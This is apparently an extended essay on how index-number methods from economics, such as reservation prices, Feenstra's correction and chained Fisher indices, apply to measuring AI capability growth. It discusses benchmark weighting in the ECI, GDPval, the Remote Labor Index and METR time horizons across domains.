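A growth factor divides a later quantity by an earlier one, so it fails for anything that did not exist at the earlier date. If a country sold no mobile phones one year and a million the next, the growth factor for phones is a million divided by zero. A Törnqvist index, which averages growth factors, would give infinite growth for the whole economy. The Paasche quantity index still works, because it values both years' quantities at later prices, and the earlier quantity of phones is simply zero. The Laspeyres and Fisher indices also need a price for phones in the earlier year, when none were sold.

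### Hicks's missing price

In 1940 the economist John Hicks proposed using the price at which demand would have been zero, now called the reservation price, as the missing price before a good's launch. A buyer is in the same position whether a good does not exist or costs too much for anyone to want it. Suppose buyers take 100 boxes of a new cereal at 3.50 dollars, and demand falls in a straight line to zero at 7 dollars. The statistician can enter 7 dollars as the price before the launch and treat the launch as an ordinary price cut to 3.50 dollars. The keenest buyer would have paid almost 7 dollars and the hundredth only 3.50, so their total gain, called the consumer surplus, is ½ × 3.50 × 100 = 175 dollars.

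A new good's reservation price, the price at which sales would fall to zero, is hard to estimate because nobody ever charged it. Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, estimated it for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989 when it already sold two other kinds of Cheerios. He used sales data from several cities to estimate how demand for each brand responds to its own price and to the prices of similar brands, and then extended the demand curve to the point of zero sales. The estimated reservation price was 7.14 dollars, about twice the actual price of 3.48 dollars, with a lower confidence limit of 4.75 dollars. The estimated consumer surplus was 78.1 million dollars a year, or 31 cents per American.

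Brands less than ten years old made up about a quarter of cereal sales. Hausman calculated that if they were all worth as much to buyers as this one, a cereal price index that ignored them would be about 25 per cent too high. He lowered this to 20 per cent because a firm with several brands can raise the prices of its old ones after launching a new one. Some of the customers who leave the old brands will buy the new one instead.

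The 25 per cent figure is at the high end because it uses weights from the later period. It values every box of the new brands at twice its price, though only the keenest buyers would have paid that much. With a quarter of spending on new brands and no other price changes, the Paasche price index is 1 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 2) = 0.80. The Laspeyres price index is 1, because the earlier basket contained none of the new brands. The Fisher index is 0.894, so an index that ignored the new brands would be about 12 per cent too high, or 1.1 per cent a year over a decade.

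The economist Timothy Bresnahan, whose comment follows Hausman's paper, doubted Hausman's estimate of the reservation price. To tell changes in cost from changes in demand, Hausman assumed that shifts in demand in one city are unrelated to shifts in others. A national advertising campaign breaks this assumption by raising sales and prices everywhere at once. Buyers then seem less sensitive to price than they are, and the estimated reservation price comes out too high. Bresnahan also objected that Hausman had kept the prices of rivals such as Kellogg fixed. A new competitor would normally push those prices down, which would add to the gain for buyers.

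### Feenstra's correction

In 1994 Robert Feenstra found a way to avoid reservation prices altogether. If buyers have a constant elasticity of substitution ε that is greater than 1, the statistician needs only that elasticity and λ, the share of later spending that still goes to goods on sale in both periods:

true price index = index for continuing goods × λ^(1/(ε−1))

Suppose the prices of continuing goods have not changed, but their share of spending, λ, has fallen to 80 per cent. With an elasticity of 3, the index is 0.8^(1/2) = 0.894, so the cost of living is 10.6 per cent lower. With an elasticity of 2 it is 20 per cent lower, and with 10 only 2.4 per cent. Heavy spending on new goods indicates that buyers value them, and the same spending implies a larger gain when old goods are poorer substitutes. If some old goods have disappeared, we divide λ by the share of earlier spending that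 went to continuing goods. If that share was 90 per cent, the cost of living falls by 5.7 per cent at an elasticity of 3, instead of 10.6.

Diewert and Feenstra (2022) acknowledge in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* that the constant-elasticity method may overstate the gains. It implies an infinite reservation price, meaning that some buyers would take a little of the good at any price. For frozen juice sold in one grocery store, the method gave gains about six times as large as a more flexible model of demand did. On Hausman's cereal data, assuming a constant elasticity roughly tripled the consumer surplus. They still consider the method the practical choice for statistical offices, since the flexible model has far more unknowns to estimate.

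The formula breaks down as the elasticity approaches 1. With an elasticity of 1.1, the same 80 per cent share implies that the cost of living has fallen by 89 per cent. If the elasticity is 1 or below, no amount of money could have made up for the absence of the new good.

### The price of light

Some new products need no reservation price because they provide an old service. A household that replaced its candles with gas lamps, and later with electric bulbs, was buying light each time. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) estimated how efficiently people had produced light since Babylonian times and used the estimates to build what he called a "true" price index for light itself. A conventional index, like the matched-model indices of the previous section, misses most of what people gain by switching to a new source of light.

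Nordhaus found that conventional indices had overstated the growth in the price of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. If a conventional index showed the price doubling, the true price would have fallen to between a 450th and an 800th of its starting level. Spread over 190 years, the error is 3.6 to 4.0 per cent a year, and the indices understate growth in the quantity of light by the same factor. Light is only one service and probably an extreme case, so this factor shouldn't be applied to the whole economy. But it shows that a modest yearly error, always in the same direction, can hide nearly all of a technological revolution.

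Many abilities that are new to AI produce services that people already provide. If a lawyer drafts a contract for 400 dollars and a model becomes able to draft an equally good one for 4 dollars, the price of a contract has fallen by 99 per cent. An index of finished services could record this fall without a reservation price. Only work that nobody could do before, such as proving a theorem that no mathematician could, needs Hicks's method.

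### Scores of zero

Capability indices usually track scores rather than prices, and a score of zero affects some kinds of average much more than others. Suppose the best model scores 50 in nine domains and 0 in a tenth. Its successor scores 10 in the tenth and still scores 50 in the others.

| Average of the ten domains | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 45.0 | 46.0 | 2% |
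| Constant elasticity of 2 | 40.5 | 44.6 | 10% |
| Geometric mean (elasticity of 1) | 0 | 42.6 | Infinite |
| Harmonic mean (elasticity of 0.5) | 0 | 35.7 | Infinite |

As in Chojecki's index, a single zero makes the overall score zero, whatever the other nine scores are, if the elasticity is 1 or less. Feenstra's formula fails at the same threshold for the same reason. The problem can arise with real data, since a published set of ten scores, discussed in the section on differences between domains, contains a zero.

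One could still use the geometric mean by replacing the zero with a small number. The index then grows by 26 per cent with a floor of 1 point, grows by 58 per cent with a floor of 0.1, and doubles with a floor of 0.01. It is hard to choose a floor from the data, because a model with a 1 per cent chance of solving each of 300 problems would still solve none of them about one time in twenty. A score of zero on such a test is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0 to about 1 per cent. The ASOTA index of Douglas and Verstyuk skips the first result on every test, so it misses the arrival of the ability.

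Latent-trait models, such as the ECI, handle zeros better. With a slope of 1, an AI model 5 units below a benchmark's difficulty should score 0.7 per cent, and one 7 units below it 0.1 per cent. Both might solve none of 300 problems, so a zero shows only that a model is well below the benchmark's difficulty, but scores on easier benchmarks can still separate the two.

This assumes that all domains share one scale, so that a model that cannot do something new is simply lower on the scale that the older tests measure. That seems reasonable if the new test is a harder kind of mathematics, but much less reasonable if the new ability is controlling a robot's hand. Mathematics and coding scores may be very weak evidence of how close a model was to controlling the hand, but the fit will still produce an estimate of that distance.

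### Slow GDP growth in a changed world

Economists and AI forecasters have argued over whether GDP could fail to reflect a technological revolution in progress. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, notes that US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960. Yet he guesses that a laptop or an internet connection in 1960 would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's yearly income, if anyone could have supplied it. In his example, a country makes equal amounts of apples and brass at equal prices, then starts to make five times as much brass at a tenth of the price. Its output grows by 200 per cent when measured at the old prices but by 36 per cent at the new ones. Wentworth concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, and that it would look smooth even after a huge jump in AI.

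Wentworth's example is another case of the Gerschenkron effect, and one reply points out that the United States introduced chaining partly to deal with it. A Fisher index gives 102 per cent for apples and brass, compared with 36. Another commenter defends the falling weight of cheap goods, arguing that an extra transistor is worth less now because early transistors helped to plan moon missions, while many of today's let people watch short videos. A third shows that GDP growth values small changes correctly at each moment, but that the sum of these changes over decades measures welfare only under special preferences. Wentworth later added that GDP at 1960 prices is no better as a measure of value, though he still thinks it shows how strange the present would look to someone from 1960.

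One of the commenters imagines a pill that adds 30 healthy years to a person's life. If the pill starts out very expensive and gradually gets cheaper, it gives GDP a large boost. If it is almost free from the first day, it adds next to nothing, and GDP may even fall as hospitals lose patients. The two cases differ because of Hicks's missing price. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz 2025) shows a similar problem with AI services. In May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so around 96 per cent of users added nothing directly to measured consumption.

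Better data could in principle solve that problem. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, mentions a project called GDP-B, which surveys people on how much money they would accept to give up new or free products. But he argues that a deeper problem would remain. Imagine an economy that produces only food, and 5 per cent more of it each year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1 per cent a year. Each good can give people only so much satisfaction in a day. As food becomes plentiful, they spend more and more of their money on music, and GDP growth drops from 5 per cent towards 1. They have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and music as well, but GDP ends up lower.

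The chained index depends on the path here because preferences are not homothetic, not because of a measurement error. The quartets enter gradually from a quantity of zero, so there is no missing surplus. If they later disappeared, GDP would fall even further, although people would be left with exactly the food they would have had anyway. The argument holds even if machines make all the food and play all the music, whereas the weak links of Jones and Tonetti require a job that only humans can do.

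The example shows only that this can happen. New goods can also grow faster than old ones, as semiconductors did, and then they raise GDP growth. Trammell gives two reasons to expect slower growth: researchers have to divide their effort among more goods, and producers learn slowly while they still make very little. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2024) describes a different gap, in a model where a steady stream of new goods can keep measured GDP growing at a positive rate even without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of goods.

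In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) try to measure what GDP leaves out from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. People whose lives have been improved by new goods should be willing to pay more to stay alive. By this measure, lifetime welfare in the United States has risen five- to sevenfold since 1940, compared with roughly twofold by a standard calculation based on consumption. The results are preliminary and fragile. Changing the assumed interest rate by one percentage point changes estimated welfare growth by one percentage point a year, and one of their main series shows welfare falling by 0.5 per cent a year since 1980, even though the internet arrived during that period.

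### Could a capability index hide a new ability?

In GDP, a new good's weight rises gradually as people start to buy it. In a weighted average of test scores, a new domain has zero weight until the index-maker adds a test and chooses a weight for it. Suppose the existing tests average 60 points and the new one, on which every model scores 0, gets a weight of 15 per cent. The index drops from 60 to 51. Splicing can remove the drop, but the new test still affects growth afterwards. If the old tests gain 10 points a year and the new one gains 2, the index slows from 10 points a year to 8.8, much as the string quartets slowed GDP. If the new test gains 40 points in its first year, the index speeds up to 14.5. In both cases, the usefulness of the new ability affects the index's growth only through the weight that the index-maker chose.

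A latent-trait index can hide a new ability more thoroughly. Suppose a model matches its predecessor on forty old benchmarks but raises the score on a new robotics benchmark from 5 to 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, this rise corresponds to 2.9 units of capability, almost three times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The fit can reconcile this rise with the forty unchanged scores by giving the robotics benchmark a steep slope. With a slope of 10, the same rise corresponds to only 0.29 units, or 7 ECI points, and a steeper slope would shrink it further. The index would then barely move, and the new ability would show up as an unusual slope or a large prediction error, which few readers of the index look at.

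Official price indices also miss the early benefits of new goods because they add those goods only after they have been on sale for a while, as Bresnahan noted in his comment on Hausman. Similarly, if testers build a benchmark only after models have begun to show an ability, its first recorded score is already above zero, and the index omits the initial rise.

Coyle and Poquiz describe a similar gap in measuring the Industrial Revolution. Tables of inputs and outputs, if anyone had kept them, would have shown more steam engines and more cotton but not the rise of the factory. Measuring that would have required counting factories and urban textile workers. The counterpart for AI would be a dated list of when a model first completed each kind of work to a professional standard. Such a list needs no weights and no division by an earlier score, but someone would still have to decide what counts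 as a new kind of work.

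## Where weights for AI domains could come from

A dated list of first completions needs no weights, but an average of several domains does. Economists take their weights from prices. A shopper who pays 3 dollars for a loaf gives up whatever else that money would have bought, so the price measures what one more loaf is worth to her, not how much she values bread as a whole. She might pay 50 dollars for the only loaf in town and nothing for a tenth loaf this week. When bread becomes plentiful, its price falls, and an index that updates its weights then gives each additional loaf less weight.

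The weights in AI indices mostly lack both properties. Artificial Analysis gives coding a quarter of the weight in its Intelligence Index, and that would still be a quarter if coding help became free or if companies started paying ten times as much for scientific work.

Expert weights have the same problem. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, scores how much AI could change each of 22 industries, using six dimensions with weights he chose himself. Cognitive work has a weight of 0.25 and regulatory obstacles 0.15. He follows OECD guidance that weights express trade-offs between dimensions, not their importance. In his weighted geometric mean, a 1.67 per cent rise in the score for regulatory obstacles offsets a 1 per cent fall in the score for cognitive work. This is a rate of exchange, like a ratio of two prices, but nobody has traded at it. Barr varies the weights in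 simulations, which can show how much the weights affect the results but not which weights are right.

### The weights inside the ECI

According to Epoch AI, the ECI gives more weight to the benchmarks that "carry the most signal". The least-squares version of the index shows roughly what this means. If p is the score that the curve predicts for a model, a small gain in capability raises the expected score at the rate

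s = α × p × (1 − p)

Here s is the benchmark's sensitivity and α is its slope. If difficulties and slopes are held fixed, scoring Δ higher than expected on one benchmark raises the model's estimated capability by about s × Δ / Σs², where the sum covers every benchmark the model took. The table applies this formula to an invented model with three results.

| Benchmark | Slope | Score | Sensitivity | Effect of one more percentage point |
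|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 ECI points |
| Medical diagnosis | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.19 ECI points |
| Legal questions | 1 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.01 ECI points |

Chess has twice the influence of diagnosis because its tasks are closer to each other in difficulty. The calculation ignores how much a correct diagnosis is worth. Value matters only when Epoch AI picks the benchmarks, because it looks for ones that are economically valuable, diverse, unsaturated and widely used. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, groups these benchmarks into five clusters: coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing.

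These weights change over time, but not always as prices would. The legal test hardly counts once models have mastered it, much as a good's price falls when it becomes plentiful. But the test would count just as little at a score of 2 per cent, when the ability is scarcest and buyers might pay the most for it. A saturated test may also just be an easy one, and clients can go on paying a great deal for better legal work after every model has passed it.

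For the ECI's own purpose, this is a reasonable way to set weights. If all the benchmarks measure the same thing, the more precise ones deserve more trust. It is less clear whether they all measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for why scores in different domains rise together. The scores may reflect a common underlying ability, or AI companies may buy training data for each domain separately and make sure that every release improves on all of them. In the second case, the scores could stop rising together as soon as the companies changed their priorities, and the choice of weights would then affect the growth rate.

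The same newsletter raises the hope that an extra ECI point at the frontier might translate into revenue, which would tie the ECI to an outside quantity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the index can combine so many benchmarks because it has no such tie. Still, if a point turned out to be worth a billion dollars, that would be a price for general capability and would not show how much of the billion came from coding and how much from law.

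### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval uses wages as a measure of economic value when choosing which occupations to cover. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those whose work is mostly digital. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn 3 trillion dollars a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, such as preparing a quote for a customer of a medical equipment maker. Other experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which is which.

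Wages determine which occupations are included but have no further effect on the score. Each occupation supplies five of the 220 tasks in the graded set, so an occupation whose workers earn 200 billion dollars a year counts the same as one whose workers earn 20 billion.

The data for value weights exist. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what each task is worth by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. These values range from 13 to 4,114 dollars, with a mean of 398. If each success counted in proportion to its task's value, the most valuable task would make up 4.7 per cent of the index, compared with 0.45 per cent under equal weights. Scores would probably be lower, because models did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

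In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent by February 2026. Brand and Burnham expect such scores to correlate with real usefulness, but they would not take even a perfect score to mean that 44 occupations had been automated, because the prompts contain everything the model needs to know about the job, which is rarely true in an office.

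### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to using market prices. It contains 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, product animations and audio editing, mostly from professionals on Upwork. The human's work on each project cost $633 on average, with a median of $200. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

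The main figure, the automation rate, is the share of projects that the AI completes to this standard, with every project counted equally. A second measure adds up what the completed projects cost when humans did them, out of a possible $143,991. The table shows four of the agents from the first round of tests.

| Agent | Share of projects | Dollars earned | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
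| Manus | 2.5% | 1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 1,180 | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 858 | 0.6% |

GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned more, so it ranks lower with equal weights and higher with price weights. This is weak evidence about the agents, because GPT-5 completed only about four projects and Grok 4 about five. But it does show a drawback of price weights, since a few expensive projects can dominate the total. The most expensive projects cost over 10,000 dollars, and completing just one of them would have raised Manus's earnings almost sevenfold.

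Mazeika and colleagues also define a measure called autoflation, the fall in the cost of the whole bundle if a client uses the cheapest acceptable method for each project:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, cheapest successful AI cost) / Σ human cost

The fraction is a Laspeyres price index, because the bundle of projects never changes. Suppose three projects cost 100, 200 and 700 dollars, and AI can do the first for 10 dollars, the second for 150 and the third not at all. The bundle then costs 860 dollars instead of 1,000, and autoflation is 14 per cent. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page instead averages the percentage savings of all projects, which in this example gives (90 + 25 + 0) / 3, or 38 per cent. Actual autoflation in the first round of tests was close to zero. It could not have exceeded 4.6 per cent even if the AI work had been free and no two agents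 had completed the same project.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the best automation rate had risen to 15.8 per cent, for Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent. The announcement gives no new figures for dollars earned or autoflation, and one can't infer them from the automation rate. The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to 150 dollars per project. If it succeeds at a project but spends 120 dollars where a freelancer charged 100, the project counts towards the automation rate but not towards autoflation.

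Prices also give different weights from hours, the unit of METR's time horizon. Brand and Burnham note that an average project in the Remote Labor Index takes a freelancer 29 hours and costs about 600 dollars, while two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more. The freelance project would count over 14 times as much as the legal work if weighted by hours, but it might count less if weighted by price.

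### Indices for professions

Artificial Analysis publishes separate indices for six fields. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases the weights on how often each capability appears in a field's tasks, using a taxonomy like O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. In the Legal Index, legal knowledge counts for 30 per cent, multi-step office work for 25, reasoning and avoiding invented answers for 15 each, long documents for 10, and using business software for 5. In the Strategy & Ops Index, using business software counts for 35 per cent and avoiding invented answers for 5.

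How often a task is done can be a poor measure of its value. If a lawyer writes 20 routine emails worth 10 dollars each and reviews one contract for 800 dollars, email makes up 95 per cent of her tasks, but the contract brings in 80 per cent of her earnings. An invented court case in one filing could also harm her more than a year of clumsy emails.

The six indices also overlap substantially. AA-Briefcase, which tests office projects, and AA-Omniscience, which tests knowledge and whether a model invents answers, together make up between 45 and 70 per cent of the weight in each index. The knowledge questions differ by field, but a model that gets better at office projects rises in all six indices, even if it has not improved at law or engineering.

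### Usage and willingness to pay

Weights could instead come from what people do with AI, as Cowen proposed. Anthropic publishes data on which occupations' tasks its users bring to Claude, and whether they hand over the whole task or work on it with the model. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses these data to study employment. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has tended to fall, or to grow more slowly, in occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks, but the lab found no clear pattern for working with the model. If the two kinds of use have different effects, an index that counts every conversation equally would miss that difference. Epoch AI's polling also suggests that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task, while GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test whole tasks.

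Weighting by usage can change results a lot, as it did in Zhu's small check on AI prices. But usage weighting, like Cowen's basket, gives almost no weight to abilities that today's models lack.

Willingness to pay can cover those abilities too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States at 172 billion dollars a year. That total covers everything people do with it, so it provides no weights for individual domains. A survey could ask people how much money they would accept to give up only coding help, or only writing help, for a month. But the separate answers may not sum to the value of the whole. A user who needs both to finish her work might ask 50 dollars for losing either one and 60 for losing everything.

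A more basic difficulty, as in the example of the shopper's loaves, is that these questions measure the value of a whole ability, while an index of growth needs the value of a small improvement. Someone might want 40 dollars to go without spelling correction and still pay nothing for a better version of it. The survey would have to ask what people would pay for the next improvement, such as a model that gets 95 contracts in 100 right instead of 90, and few users could answer that reliably.

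### When AI makes a task cheap

Suppose a fixed test contains 100 translations and 100 floor plans, and a human charges 100 dollars for each. At first, AI completes 20 translations and 10 floor plans. A year later, it completes all 100 translations, and the market price of a translation drops to 2 dollars. In the second year, it goes from 10 floor plans to 40, and prices do not change.

| Weights | Growth in the first year | Growth in the second year |
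|---|---|---|
| Human prices ($100 and $100) | 267% | 27% |
| New market prices ($2 and $100) | 15% | 250% |
| Chained Fisher index | 106% | 250% |

At the new prices, completely mastering translation adds only 15 per cent. Translation improved the most and lost nearly all its weight as a result, just as tractors did in the Soviet Union. Human prices avoid this, but they still value a translation at 100 dollars even though nobody has to pay that any more.

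Human prices show how much paid human work AI could do, which matters to someone worried about jobs. A company deciding what to improve next should care more about market prices, which show how much one more completed task is worth now. Over the two years, the chained index grows 7.2-fold, rather than falling between the 4.7-fold growth at human prices and the 4.0-fold growth at the new market prices. It grows faster because it counts each domain's improvement while that domain is still expensive, and lowers the domain's weight only afterwards. If AI mastered one domain after another in this way, a chained index could far outpace any index with fixed weights.

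In practice, the price of a task may stay far above the cost of running the model. An expert's work on a GDPval deliverable cost 361 dollars on average, 474 times as much as GPT-5's. But Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the cost when an expert reviews GPT-5's work, for 86 dollars, and redoes the task whenever the AI's version is not better. With GPT-5's win rate of 39 per cent, the average is about 307 dollars, a saving of only 15 per cent. A domain's weight would collapse only once people no longer had to check the AI's work.

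Weights based on human wages have changed little so far. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment since November 2022 has grown by 1.1 per cent a year in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 2.0 per cent a year in the least exposed fifth. These figures cover only 25,000 firms that use one payroll company. If average wages rose equally in both groups, the most exposed group's total wages would have fallen by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the least exposed group's.

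The lab also notes that its exposure measures leave out how demand responds when AI lowers prices. This response matters for the weights too. If translations became 50 times cheaper and clients ordered 50 times as many, total spending would not change. The jobs may also change. In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, clients were combining tasks in new ways, and AI-related projects had larger budgets. A bundle of older freelance projects therefore becomes outdated even if its prices are right.

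### Abilities that do harm

A market price measures what an ability is worth to the buyer and leaves out the harm to everyone else. If a criminal pays 1,000 dollars for a break-in that costs a hospital 100,000 dollars, the break-in counts as 1,000 dollars of value at market prices, although people as a whole are much worse off. Statisticians would also never see most such payments. Legal sales would miss much of the ability too, because AI companies try to block harmful requests, so a model could become far better at attacking computer systems without any increase in sales of that service.

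Benchmarks have the opposite problem, since they count the ability as progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page lists cybersecurity among the model's strengths and reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench. OpenAI also says that Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework, and that it has strengthened protections against misuse.

Giving cyberattack a negative weight would make a poor index. With weights of 1 for medicine and −1 for cyberattack, the index would not change if a model doubled both abilities, though doctors and security officers would both want to know about the change. The sign is also uncertain, because the skill that finds a weakness for an attacker can also find it for the people who need to repair it. A separate index for cyberattack seems better, because gains in other domains could not hide gains in cyberattack.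 Epoch AI's Cyber ECI is a step towards this and includes many cyber benchmarks that the general index leaves out. It measures cyber ability without judging how much harm that ability could do.

### Several indices for several purposes

Official statisticians also use more than one price index. The United States has one consumer price index for all urban residents, another for wage earners and clerical workers, and a chained one. Econbrowser's *Inflation Adjusted Average Hourly Earnings below February 2026 Levels* (2026) compares real wages using these three, a version without housing costs, and a private index of everyday prices. All five show a fall in real wages since February 2026, which is 1.4 per cent using the version without housing costs. When every index shows the same direction of change, as here, a reader can be fairly confident of it without deciding which index is best.

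Capability indices could be divided up in a similar way.

| Question | Basket | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| How much paid human work could AI do? | Complete jobs that people do now | Human prices in a fixed year |
| How much more useful is AI to its users? | Current requests, plus tasks that models still fail | Value of one more success, renewed every year |
| Should this firm buy the new model? | The firm's own tasks | What each task costs the firm |
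| Is a certain attack getting easier? | The steps of that attack | None, with each step reported separately |
| Is AI progress speeding up? | Many overlapping benchmarks | Precision of each benchmark, as in the ECI |

Users with different weights could get very different growth figures. Suppose that in one year a model's measured ability grows by a factor of 2 in coding, 1.1 in law and 5 in cyberattack. A software firm that gives coding a weight of 80 per cent and law 20 per cent would get growth of 82 per cent. A law firm with weights of 10 and 90 per cent would get 19 per cent. A government office that watches for cyberattacks should use the factor of 5 instead of either figure.

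A few such measures already exist. Epoch AI's tests on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, fit the third row. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average score of 65 per cent. That score is useful to Epoch AI and organisations with similar work, but probably of very little use to a hospital.

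Measures of this kind are expensive because people have to judge the work. One comparison in GDPval takes an expert over an hour. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, which it adjusted to match the human verdicts on older models. Those models had an average success rate of 3.3 per cent. The AI judge ranked the models well but gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8 per cent, while human judges gave it 8.3 per cent. That is a 5.7-fold improvement on the older models' average by the AI judge's scores, but a 2.5-fold improvement by the human scores. For now, a cheaper index that relies on an AI judge could help a buyer choose between models but would badly overstate how fast they are improving.

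## How far growth rates differ between AI domains

The choice of weights matters only if the domains grow at different rates. If a model's coding improves by a factor of 2 in a year and its legal work by a factor of 1.1, any weighted average of the two gives a growth factor between 1.1 and 2. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from law to coding adds 0.1 × (2 − 1.1) = 0.09 to that factor. If both had doubled, a software firm and a law firm would get the same growth rate however differently they weighted the two domains.

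These limits apply to arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, and so to the Laspeyres, Paasche, Fisher and Törnqvist indices. For a chain index, they hold only within each link. In the example of translations and floor plans, the chained Fisher index grew faster than either domain because growth alternated between the two. This cannot happen if all domains grow at the same rate in each period.

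In 1936 Wassily Leontief showed that goods whose quantities always change in the same ratio can count as a single good. If a country always bakes 1,000 loaves for every computer it builds, making 10 per cent more of both raises output by 10 per cent at any prices. Hicks, in *Value and Capital* (1939), showed the same for goods whose prices always change in the same ratio, even if their quantities do not. In the first bread-and-computers example, total output grew by 11.6 per cent at first-year prices. If both prices had risen by 10 per cent, output would also have grown by 11.6 per cent at second-year prices, because the value of each year's output would have been 10 per cent higher.

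Hicks's condition removes disagreements between early and late weights, but two firms that value coding and law differently could still disagree about growth, even if neither ever changes its weights. Leontief's condition removes both kinds of disagreement, so it is the one to test on AI. It requires capability to grow at the same rate in every domain, though the levels can differ. If a model stayed fifty times worse at one kind of work than at another, every basket would still show the same growth.

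### Strong models lead almost everywhere

Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median is 0.79 within a category, such as coding, and 0.68 across categories, so a model that leads in mathematics usually does well in coding too. People sometimes take these correlations as evidence that the weights hardly matter.

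This supports using one index to rank models, but we can infer very little about growth from it. Suppose three successive models have time horizons of 10, 40 and 160 minutes in coding and of 10, 11 and 12 minutes in law. The models rank in the same order in both domains, so the rank correlation is 1, but the time horizon has grown 16-fold in coding and by a fifth in law.

Part of the correlation also comes from the wide spread of release dates. The models with METR time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Epoch AI points out that almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Rankings on a benchmark that covers only recent models can differ more from those on other benchmarks. Many pairs of benchmarks also have few models in common (Epoch AI required at least five).

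### Time horizons outside software

Comparing growth across domains requires a common unit, and human working time is the best candidate so far. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies it to nine existing benchmarks, with tasks ranging from science questions and mathematics contests to operating a computer and driving a Tesla. The results date from July 2025, so the levels are long out of date, but the paper remains the broadest comparison of growth rates.

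In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, horizons ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so computer use is about two years behind if each doubling takes 4 months. Leontief's condition allows such a large difference in level because the growth rates hardly differ. Self-driving was the exception, with horizons doubling about every 20 months.

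Doubling times that look close together imply very different yearly growth. If a horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. That factor is 64 for a doubling time of 2 months, 4 for 6 months and 1.5 for 20 months. Even the "similar" intellectual domains could differ 16-fold in yearly growth, although the estimates are too rough to establish that they do.

Most public scores are overall percentages, which do not show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Where METR had only such a score, it assumed the same rate of decline as in its own software tasks. For one set of mathematics problems, it estimated human completion times from how long a contestant should spend on each question. For driving, it relied on the time between failures.

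Time horizon does not work as a measure of AI capability on video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 per cent of questions correctly on clips shorter than 2 minutes and 67.4 per cent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put the model's horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, mostly because questions about long videos are not much harder than questions about short ones.

The choice of domains probably makes growth look more uniform than it is. Benchmark designers may prefer fields where they expect progress soon, and tasks that are cheap to run and score are also easy to train on. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, use skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out.

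### Software and cyber in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses a success rate of 80 per cent, whereas METR's best-known figures use 50 per cent, so any comparison between the two has to allow for this difference. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts that model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The threshold alone makes an almost 11-fold difference here, which could be mistaken for a gap between domains if each were measured at a different threshold.

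Growth rates are less sensitive. In METR's logistic model, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^β, where β measures how steeply success falls with length. A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, so

50% horizon / 80% horizon = 2^(ln 4 / β)

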